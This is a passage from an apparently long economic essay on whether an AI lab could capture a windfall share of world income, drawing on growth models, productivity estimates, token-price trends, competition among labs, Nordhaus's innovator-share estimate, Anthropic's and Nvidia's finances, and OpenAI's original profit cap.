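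AI that speeds up its own improvement could turn a short lead into a long one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled research sectors that feed into one another. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led within six years to a singularity, meaning growth so fast that output in the model becomes infinite. Korinek co-wrote that paper, but the scenarios he wrote with Jones and others contain almost none of this effect. Even in their most extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI, because physical tasks hold research back. They call that a likely lower bound, since their model omits some feedback between research and automation.

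Both papers describe a whole economy, but a single firm gains an advantage only if it keeps its improvements to itself. If its ideas leak through publications, departing staff or rivals who study its products, faster research mostly gives everyone better AI.

Scarce computing power could also shift some of the gain from AI from workers to whoever owns the machines. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario for 2030, AI would raise wages by 5.5 percent if people could build machines quickly enough to keep their rental price unchanged. With a slower supply, the rental price rises by 4.6 percent and wages rise by only 1.9 percent. A lab would collect this extra rent if it owned its chips but pay it if it rented them.

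Finally, a firm can reinvest its profit. Suppose it earns 0.01 percent of world income, about $12 billion a year, and its profit grows by 60 percent annually while the world economy grows by 5 percent. To reach one percent it has to grow a hundredfold relative to the world:

years needed = ln(100) ÷ ln(1.60 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 11

After eleven years, the firm would earn $2.1 trillion and world income would be $205 trillion. Small changes in the assumptions have very large effects.

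| Firm's yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years from 0.01% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 11 |
| 30% | 5% | 22 |
| 6.5% | 5% | 325 |
| 60% | 50% | 71 |

A firm that earns 6.5 percent on its capital, the ordinary return after depreciation in Korinek and colleagues' model, needs more than three centuries even if it reinvests everything it earns. Compounding helps a firm only if it keeps earning far more than others do. This argument is hard to combine with explosive growth, as the last row shows. If full automation lets everybody's capital grow by 50 percent a year, a firm that grows by 60 percent gains ground quite slowly.

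At the original pace, the firm would have 10 percent of world income after 16 years and all of it after 22, so its growth has to slow, usually because it runs out of new customers. Economists call young companies that grow very fast "Luttmer rockets", and Trammell and Patel note that these companies grow largely by taking market share from older ones. A company with 1 percent of a market can multiply its sales by fifty this way, but one with 60 percent can't double them. Growth also slows because firms tend to make their best investments first, suppliers raise their prices, employees leave to found competitors, and governments begin to scrutinize the firm.

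AI might weaken some of these limits. A company whose models can do many kinds of work could move into accounting once it had saturated programming, then into law and then engineering. Its AI workers also couldn't resign to start a rival. This makes a long run of fast growth more plausible for an AI lab than for an oil company, but the lab would still have to charge high prices in each new market, and it would face competitors there.

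### When some work stays with people

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who projects growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.5 percent in total over a decade. At Amodei's rates, the economy would be 2.6 to 6.2 times its present size after ten years.

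Many economists expect slower growth because of bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that each of us has about 100 million times as many transistors on our desk as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers do their part almost instantly, but someone still has to decide what to compute next.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turned this idea into a model. Production consists of many tasks. A machine can fully replace a person within one task, but the tasks are complements, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. They call the slow tasks "weak links". If AI made some tasks unlimited and free, output would rise to:

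new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of spending that went to those tasks before, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely good software would make the country only 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti assume that work a person could do remotely at a computer accounts for a third of output, or half of labour income. With their preferred σ of 0.3, an unlimited supply of that work would raise output by 18 percent. With σ at 0.5 the gain would be 50 percent, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

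The effect on spending is named after the economist William Baumol. A string quartet needs the same four musicians and forty minutes as it did in 1800, so concerts have become expensive compared with goods that factories make ever faster. If a task accounts for 10 percent of all spending, σ is 0.5, and AI cuts the task's price to a hundredth, people buy about eleven times as much of it, but its share of spending falls to 1.1 percent. This has already happened to computing, which is everywhere and costs very little. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, business investment in computers and software peaks at around 4 percent of GDP. A lab that drives prices down this way may greatly benefit the world while shrinking its own market.

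In the long run, everything in Jones and Tonetti's model depends on the last few tasks.

| Tasks that people still do in the end | Capital share | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stays near 36% | Gradually accelerates |
| 3% of tasks, permanently | Falls to zero | Eventually falls to about 0.5% a year |

The top row is the world Trammell and Patel describe and the bottom row is its opposite, yet the two differ in only 3 percent of tasks. When Jones and Tonetti let automation continue at its historical pace, the three growth paths look the same for the next 75 years, so economic data could not distinguish them until long after investors had invested. Growth in that version reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In a faster version, where machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer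 industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

These results depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks firms had automated each year since 1950, a step they call "heroic". They conclude from these estimates that machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. This would not undermine the general logic of weak links, but it might change the timing.

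Some people who expect rapid AI progress accept this reasoning but think automation will come sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) responds to Jones's scenario of 13 percent growth by 2040 and predicts at least 30 percent because of earlier automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Jones also worked with Korinek on a scenario for 2030 in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15 percent and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. They assign it no probability, but it shows that someone can believe tasks are complementary and still allow for a very large shift of income towards capital within a few years.

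### Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent

The best-known sceptical number dates from 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it measures how well an economy uses what it has. The calculation is short:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

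*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains where the first number, 0.66 percent, came from. One study estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and another that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Multiplying that share by a cost saving of roughly 14 percent per task gives the 0.66 percent. The effect on GDP is a little larger, near 1 percent according to MIT Sloan, the business school at Acemoglu's university.

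The multiplication is sound for small changes, and Korinek and colleagues use a version of it. In their middle scenario, labour receives 60 percent of income, AI affects 30 percent of workers' tasks, people use it 40 percent of the time when those tasks come up, and it cuts the cost by about 36 percent each time. Productivity rises by about 3 percent by 2030, which is nearly five times Acemoglu's figure in a shorter period, entirely because the inputs differ.

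Acemoglu took those inputs from research on the models of 2023 and their predecessors, and the models of late 2026 can do far more. The critique's main objection is that he claimed to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excluded its most important channels at the start. A formula based on cost savings can't count a drug or material that nobody could have produced before. But his estimate had changed little by June 2026, when he expected a gain of roughly 0.55 percent over the coming decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*.

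American statistics since then give some support to each side. Output per hour of work grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to March 2026. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said the 2025 data showed companies beginning to benefit from their earlier investments in AI, although he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, points to a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure rose by only 0.07 percent over the same year.

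That is weak evidence for Acemoglu's estimate, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. An effect that small would be hard to distinguish from normal swings in productivity, and one poor year could hide a larger effect. But it is evidence against the idea that AI had already transformed the American economy by early 2026. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, Imas finds gains mostly in studies of particular tasks and firms.

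### What economists and AI researchers forecast

Models can produce almost any growth rate, so it helps to know which rates informed people find believable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. Trammell is a co-author. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

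Participants considered three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, it is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person.

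Economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. All groups considered rapid progress the least likely. The table gives median forecasts of yearly US growth, with the AI company staff and policy researchers combined as "AI experts".

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
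| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth averaged 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025. Even the AI experts, told to assume that machines outdo people at most things, gave a median forecast of 5.3 percent for two decades later. That would be excellent for a rich country, but it is about a third of the rate in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

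The economists' most common reason was that new technologies take time to raise productivity noticeably, as electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to do so. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The median forecasts don't show how much uncertainty there was. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers for the rapid scenario, the result was a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4 percent in the late 2040s.

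Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a finding that only 5.2 percent of the variation in economic forecasts lay between scenarios with different AI capabilities. Nearly all of it remained when forecasters assumed the same capabilities, so they disagreed mainly about what capable AI does to an economy.

The survey is a limited test of Trammell and Patel's argument. Its rapid scenario covers most tasks, while their argument requires a machine substitute for practically all of them, and in Jones and Tonetti's model that difference greatly changes the outcome. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, but very few took part. Only two of the 69 economists belonged to the especially well-known group. The answers also predate most of the AI progress of 2026.

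### What each side has to assume

Trammell and Patel's conclusion depends on buyers accepting a machine-made version of nearly everything, and on people being able to keep making more of the machines. Jones and Tonetti's slow forecasts require people to keep doing some essential tasks for decades. Acemoglu's estimate assumes that firms will find AI profitable for only about a twentieth of tasks over ten years, with modest savings on each. Acemoglu's premise looks the weakest now, because it requires companies to make little use of abilities that AI already has. Choosing between the other two is harder, because the choice depends on the last few percent of tasks, and nobody has much evidence about those.

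These premises don't settle whether a single firm could earn a windfall, and slow growth doesn't rule one out. Karger and colleagues calculate from economists' median forecasts that the US economy in 2050 would be $11 trillion larger with rapid AI progress than in the economists' overall forecast. If world output grows by 2.5 percent a year, one percent of it in 2050 will be about $2.2 trillion. A firm could reach that by keeping a fifth of the extra American output, even if it earned nothing abroad. In the generous case worked out earlier, the firm kept 15 cents of every dollar of work that AI did, so keeping a fifth is ambitious but not absurd.

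The growth models mostly can't be used to predict whether a firm could keep that much, because they assume competitive markets in which nobody earns more than the ordinary return. People who expect a windfall have to assume that AI will be good enough to replace a large number of workers but scarce enough for its owner to charge much of what those workers cost.

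## Falling AI prices and the question of who keeps the gains

On 20 January 2025, a Chinese lab called DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was the best model of that kind at the time. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored higher than o1 on a school mathematics competition (79.8 percent against 79.2) and lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.7). Labs charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of o1's output, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for the same amount from R1. R1 was also an open-weight model, so other companies could run it and try to undercut DeepSeek.

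A week later, on 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI, fell 17 percent. The company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Investors were reacting partly to DeepSeek's statement that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. If a little-known lab could nearly match the leading labs for so little money, perhaps those labs needed fewer chips than investors had thought, and perhaps they had nothing scarce to sell.

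The worry about chips has been wrong so far. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $39.3 billion when R1 came out to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. The worry about the labs has become more serious. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but two newer open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. By August 2026, Fireworks, which runs AI models for other businesses, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI was processing in March for developers who build on its models.

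### The price of the best model and the price of last year's best

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a test. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. Graylin's figure for 2026 is more conservative, at more than tenfold a year.

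The price of the best model available has hardly moved.

| Model | On sale | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Early 2025 | $60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Early 2025 | $2.19 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | $50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mid-2026 | $0.87 |

The Fable price comes from Lauricella, in *How Anthropic makes money*, and the other 2026 prices from Graylin. A customer who always buys near the top of the range pays about as much per token as before and gets a far better model. A collapse in the price of old abilities therefore hurts a lab mainly on models that it is about to replace anyway. (Token prices are only a rough guide to the cost of a job, since some models use many more tokens than others to do it.)

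Open-weight developers have also begun to charge more for their best work. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), on 1 September 2026 the best open model trailed the best closed model by three points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and cost 60 percent as much. By comparison, R1 had cost less than 4 percent as much as o1. DeepSeek's current price shows that very cheap models still exist, but models close to the best are no longer among them.

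Estimates of how far open models trail depend on the test. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the period since January 2026, a gap about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In cybersecurity, the best open model was six to seven months behind in October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). An earlier comparison of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train towards public tests, even by accident, so the longer lag is probably closer to what a customer with unusual work would notice.

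A lead of a few months is worth more to some customers than to others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks, in human working hours, that a model can complete half the time. From METR's data, Mozilla calculates that open models are 4.4 months behind, which means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. That matters to a company whose tasks take twelve hours. Mozilla found that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours, so there is little reason to pay for the lead. As open models improve, they become good enough for more of the world's existing work, and the labs that sell closed models have to keep finding customers with harder problems.

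### Why interchangeable products earn little profit

Suppose two labs can each review a contract for $10 in computing costs, and customers can't tell their reviews apart. If one lab charges $200, the other can take all its customers by charging $190, and the first will respond by charging $180. The labs will stop cutting prices near $10, because below that they would lose money on each review. But at $10, neither lab recovers what it spent on training its model.

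Airlines have a version of this problem. A flight costs almost the same to operate whether the last seat is full or empty, and most passengers pick the cheaper of two similar flights. As a result, the industry has spent decades selling a very useful service for very little profit. In June 2025 its trade association, IATA, forecast a net margin of 3.7 percent for the year, or about $7 per passenger. An AI company with that margin would need $32 trillion in annual revenue to make a profit equal to one percent of world output. That is more than the $30 trillion total market that Anthropic reportedly planned to present to investors.

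The economist Brad DeLong, in *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, expects AI labs to end up in this "Airline Scenario". A rival can train a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one, which is known as distillation, and open-weight models pull prices down further. Each answer also uses computing and electricity, so it costs well above zero to produce, unlike one more copy of a word processor. He thinks the lasting value is in trusted data, in how a business organises its work, and perhaps in the software that connects a model to both. Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft are also spending huge sums to defend their existing businesses, and they can afford to leave a newcomer with no profit margin.

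DeLong gives two reasons to doubt his own forecast. He once held the same view of Google and Facebook and was very wrong, and he assumes without having demonstrated that AI will be a commodity business. Google's search engine also had competitors, but it was free, so users had no prices to compare, and its profit came from advertisers who wanted to reach them. A lab that sells tokens to companies is in a weaker position, because corporate buyers do compare prices.

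In the AI deployments that Graylin studied with Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson, companies using the same technology for the same purposes had very different results. More than three-quarters of the hardest problems they faced concerned staff, data and the redesign of work. When people had to approve the AI's steps, the median productivity gain was 30 percent, less than half the figure for agents that worked more independently. Since the difference came from how each company organised itself, Graylin expects the labs to get little of the gain. He expects competition to pass it on from the companies that use AI to their customers. For example, if AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, the price of a $4 loaf falls towards 40 cents.

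The argument works only if users have other good models to choose from, as the companies in the study did. Graylin offers DeepSeek's prices as evidence that they will, and points out that on 31 May 2026, Chinese open models filled six of the top ten places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But its users are unusually willing to switch, and a ranking by use is weak evidence of where companies spend most of their money. Graylin concedes that frontier models will keep an edge, but compares them to supercars in a world that runs on buses and mopeds.

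He also thinks the Chinese labs will keep publishing their models. Alibaba gives its Qwen models away because they bring customers to its cloud service and partners to China. People have downloaded them more than 700 million times. A lab that sells only models has to compete with companies that can give models away to promote other products.

### Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2 percent

The best-known estimate of how much innovators usually keep comes from William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He calculated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers.

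Nordhaus looked at American businesses outside farming and asked how far profits rose above an ordinary return on capital when productivity improved. If innovators kept most of the gain, profits should have risen strongly with productivity. If rivals copied them quickly, prices should have fallen instead, and that is mostly what he found. In his estimate, innovators got about 7 percent of the value at first, and that share then eroded by about 20 percent a year as others caught up. A discount rate of 9 percent a year, which makes later benefits count for less, reproduces his answer:

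share kept = first share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + erosion rate)

share kept = 7% × 9 ÷ (9 + 20) ≈ 2.2%

The formula also suggests that the innovator's share depends heavily on how quickly rivals imitate it. If rivals catch up in four months on average, the erosion rate is 300 percent a year, and the innovator keeps only 0.2 percent. Even an innovator that initially captured half the value would keep only 1.5 percent. A lab can do better by releasing another improvement every few months and collecting a new initial share each time, but it has to pay to develop each one.

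In the earlier example, where AI did $20 trillion of work a year, even a 2.2 percent share would be $440 billion. The first share of 7 percent would be $1.4 trillion, which would put a single firm slightly above the windfall threshold if it received all of it. But Nordhaus's figure covers all innovators together, so his average makes a windfall for one company look unlikely without ruling it out.

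The fifty-year average for American innovation also covers very different cases, from ideas that nobody could own to firms that dominated their industries for decades. People who expect a windfall believe AI will be an exception, like those firms. Their case needs more than the claim that AI replaces workers. Tractors replaced workers too, but tractor makers never took a noticeable share of the world's income, because farmers could choose between brands.

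However, Nordhaus's method has a weakness when applied to a technology that replaces labour. Labour's share of American income was fairly steady in the period he studied, so his data can't be used to tell what happens when it falls a long way. He also counts only profit above the ordinary return on capital, so his measure would miss most of what owners receive in the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe. And a lab with AI workers could stop selling them to law firms and open its own law firm. It would then compete with other law firms, and that competition may be less intense than competition with other labs.

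### Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold while prices fell

The best evidence against all this is the growth in the labs' sales. Few commodity businesses have ever grown as fast as Anthropic. Its annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company calculates this figure by scaling up the latest 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions to a full year.

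Revenue rises when the amount sold grows faster than the price falls. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, gave Lauricella the example of Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites and offers them Claude. In its July 2026 data, the average price of a token fell by 13.6 percent and the number of tokens rose by 59 percent:

change in spending = 1.59 × 0.864 ≈ 1.37

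Spending therefore rose 37 percent. A 16 percent increase in tokens would have offset the lower price. Rolfes calls this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. But some of the extra use would probably have come even at the old price, because models were improving and new customers were arriving. Large price cuts are also much harder to offset. If Anthropic had to match DeepSeek's price, it would need to sell almost thirty times as many tokens to keep its revenue steady.

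Anthropic has not had to do that so far. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Without those reductions, third-quarter revenue would have been a little over 3 percent higher. At that pace, customers would pay about 13 percent less after a year. The price of a fixed level of ability falls by 90 percent or more over the same period, so Anthropic evidently persuades most of its customers to move to newer models before the old ones become cheap.

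Anthropic's costs per token have been falling too. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (DeLong, 2026) reconstructs an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that newer chips produce 17 to 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation and cost about 70 percent more to own and run. That would cut the hardware cost of a token to between a tenth and an eighteenth of its previous level. SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic's gross margin on running its models, the share of the price left after the direct cost of producing an answer, rose from about 38 percent to over 70 percent within a year, even as Anthropic cut some prices. Rolfes, who tried to count every cost of serving customers, estimated a margin of only 44 percent for the business.

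Graylin replies that much of this demand is a passing "token-maxing" frenzy among companies rushing to use AI agents. According to DeLong's summary, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made a similar argument in August, saying that the second quarter of 2026 was an anomaly and that multiplying its revenue by four overstated the trend. He was wrong about that, since revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter. His argument about cost was stronger. He wrote that a railway can use its tracks for decades but a model is out of date within months, so a lab can't treat training as a one-time cost. DeLong answers that models go out of date quickly only if new ones keep getting much better, in which case customers should be willing to pay more for them.

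In the longer run, Graylin expects people to run out of uses for more AI. Energy use per person in rich countries stopped rising in the 1990s, although energy kept getting more useful, and he thinks demand for tokens will level off in the same way. He may be right eventually, but energy use grew for well over a century first. AI agents can also use tokens on long tasks without anybody having to read them, so human attention limits demand less than it seems to. A lab could earn a windfall for many years before demand stopped growing.

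The slowdown that Anthropic reported before its share sale is more worrying for the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and also mentions claims that people use less AI in the summer. If he is right about the models, customers took a good deal of business elsewhere because of a single disappointing quarter, which would support Graylin's claim that they have no loyalty to any lab.

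### High fixed costs and the forecast of an uncatchable lead

The contract reviewers who cut their price to $10 can't charge so little forever, because somebody has to pay for training. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), argue that this could leave the industry with only a few companies. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs relatively little, so a large lab can spread the training cost over more customers than a small one can. The same model can also write software, answer patients' questions and check accounts, which gives a general lab an advantage over a specialist. Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition when they wrote, but worried that one or two companies could come to dominate the market, or that cloud companies could favour their own models.

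A rough rule gives the number of labs that can survive:

number of labs ≤ industry's yearly profit before training ÷ yearly cost of staying at the frontier

If customers bring in $60 billion a year after the cost of serving them, and each lab must spend $15 billion a year to keep up, there is room for four labs. A price war that halves the $60 billion leaves room for two, which can then raise their prices. U.S. airlines went through something like this. After bankruptcies and mergers, four carriers had roughly 80 percent of domestic traffic, and for some years they made good money.

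Training a model costs the same whether it has a million customers or a hundred million, so DeLong seems to go too far when he says there are no economies of scale in AI models. He argues that labs must always train the next model and then pay again to run it, and the cost of running a model does rise with every customer. The greater threat to Korinek and Vipra's conclusion is a competitor that doesn't need to recover the cost of training from selling the model. Alibaba can recover it from its cloud business, and a government can decide never to recover it. With enough such competitors, closed labs could be unable to raise prices much even if there were only a few of them.

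Anthropic once expected the leading AI companies to escape this competition. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch described in April 2023, the company sought up to $5 billion over two years. It wrote that the firms with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It reasoned that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, which would pay for better models and help build them.

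Those years are nearly over, and no lab is yet too far ahead for the others to catch. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's index, and Google was the closest it had been since February. Five days later, Google released a model that beat Opus 5.5 on several tests, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). Open models are a few months behind all three companies.

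But the forecast was about the years after 2026, so it could still come true. Anthropic hasn't given up the idea, though it now sounds more anxious about it. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and it warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In 2023 the company told investors that a few firms would pull ahead of the rest, and it now admits that it may be among those left behind. The leading group has stayed small, as Korinek and Vipra's argument would predict, but its members overtake one another too often for any of them to charge monopoly prices.

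### Nvidia's profits and the labs' computing bills

For now, the chipmaker Nvidia earns the largest profits in AI. It made $65.3 billion after tax in the three months to 25 October 2026, nearly four times Anthropic's revenue for a similar quarter and more than twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent. It made $125 billion over two quarters, and a full year at the latest pace would earn it $261 billion, which is far above Saudi Aramco's record of $161 billion and about 0.2 percent of world output. Nvidia's profit would have to grow almost fivefold to count as a windfall, but it is much closer than any lab's.

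Nvidia does so well because computing power is scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. While that lasts, even labs with interchangeable models don't have to cut prices to cost, since no rival has enough chips to serve everybody. But whoever owns the chips can ask for most of the gap between the labs' prices and their costs. DeLong wondered in July whether chip makers and cloud companies would raise their prices enough to take back some of the labs' margin. In the third quarter Anthropic needed more capacity than it had reserved and bought it at short notice. Deutscher reports a $5 billion charge for the extra capacity, against $17 billion of revenue. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on these purchases. Without staff share awards and a $2 billion charge linked to employees' charitable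 donations, it would have made $2.5 billion, a margin of 15 percent, down from 19 percent a quarter earlier.

OpenAI's position in 2025 was worse. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to accounts cited by Cape Fear Advisors. Payments to Microsoft made up close to half of those costs and exceeded OpenAI's total revenue.

The cloud companies' profits are harder to interpret. Epoch AI notes that their investment in data centres and equipment has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. They don't yet know what that investment will earn. They also own shares in the labs. Graylin writes that gains on stakes in private AI companies made up nearly 60 percent of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026. The labs spend much of the money they raise on the cloud companies' computing services, so a fall in the labs' value would hurt both the cloud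 companies' investments and their sales.

Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which works out at roughly $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. Some of the contracts require it to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. Mowshowitz calculates that, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But the commitments make it vulnerable to the price war that Graylin and DeLong expect, because its revenue would fall while much of its computing bill stayed the same.

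PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent and between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to be worth the $965 billion at which private investors valued it in May. With a margin below 35 percent, its fair value would be 70 to 81 percent lower. Rolfes estimates the current margin at 44 percent, so a ten-point drop would be enough to eliminate most of the company's value. Investors had seen the third-quarter loss by the time of the share sale, yet Anthropic still priced its shares above the range it had first proposed (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

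Nvidia's margin may not last either. As an equipment maker, Cisco is more like Nvidia than like the labs, which Graylin compares it to. Nvidia's 75 percent margin gives every large customer a reason to look for another supplier, and several can design chips themselves. Nearly a third of Anthropic's commitments at the end of September were leases with Google and Broadcom for computing power from Google's chips.

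## OpenAI's profit cap, from 2019 to its removal

By March 2019, when OpenAI had about 100 employees and no commercial products, it had already decided who would get the money if it became extraordinarily profitable. It had started in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shares to sell, and it now wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff. So it created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, put the nonprofit's board in charge of it, and set a profit cap, a limit on the total return each investor could receive. The first investors could make at most 100 times their money (OpenAI, 2019), and the nonprofit would own everything above that.

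OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so investors were buying a claim on perhaps a hundredth of the total. OpenAI was treating the value it created as roughly equal to the returns it could pay out, which assumes that it would capture nearly all of that value.

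Every investor and every employee with a stake also signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came before their financial interests. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own stakes, and those who did couldn't vote on payouts or on other matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race in which safety suffered.

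In a 2019 interview with TechCrunch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". (In physics, a light cone is everything that a signal sent from here could ever reach.) In a 2023 New York Times profile, quoted in *CEO of OpenAI (ChatGPT) Sam Altman Interview*, the journalist Cade Metz summed up Altman's "grand idea" as capturing much of the world's wealth through AGI and then redistributing it. Altman mentioned $100 billion, $1 trillion and $100 trillion. The lowest figure is less than Alphabet's profit in 2025, and the highest is most of what the world produces in a year. He wasn't sure how OpenAI would hand out the money, but thought AGI could help with that.

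Altman's remarks are weak evidence about future profits, because anyone raising money has good reason to talk this way. The cap is slightly better evidence of what he believed, because it would have reduced his investors' profits if he turned out to be right. But they gave up very little by accepting it in 2019, when a hundredfold return was a remote prospect.

### How the cap worked

An investor who put in $10 million with a cap of 100 times could receive at most $1 billion in total. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later investors to get lower caps because they took less risk. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to a single-digit multiple, apparently for new investors.

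The nonprofit held the residual claim. If it stood last in line, its money would be

nonprofit's share = total paid out − sum of all the caps

or nothing, if the caps came to more than the payout. Here is an example with invented amounts.

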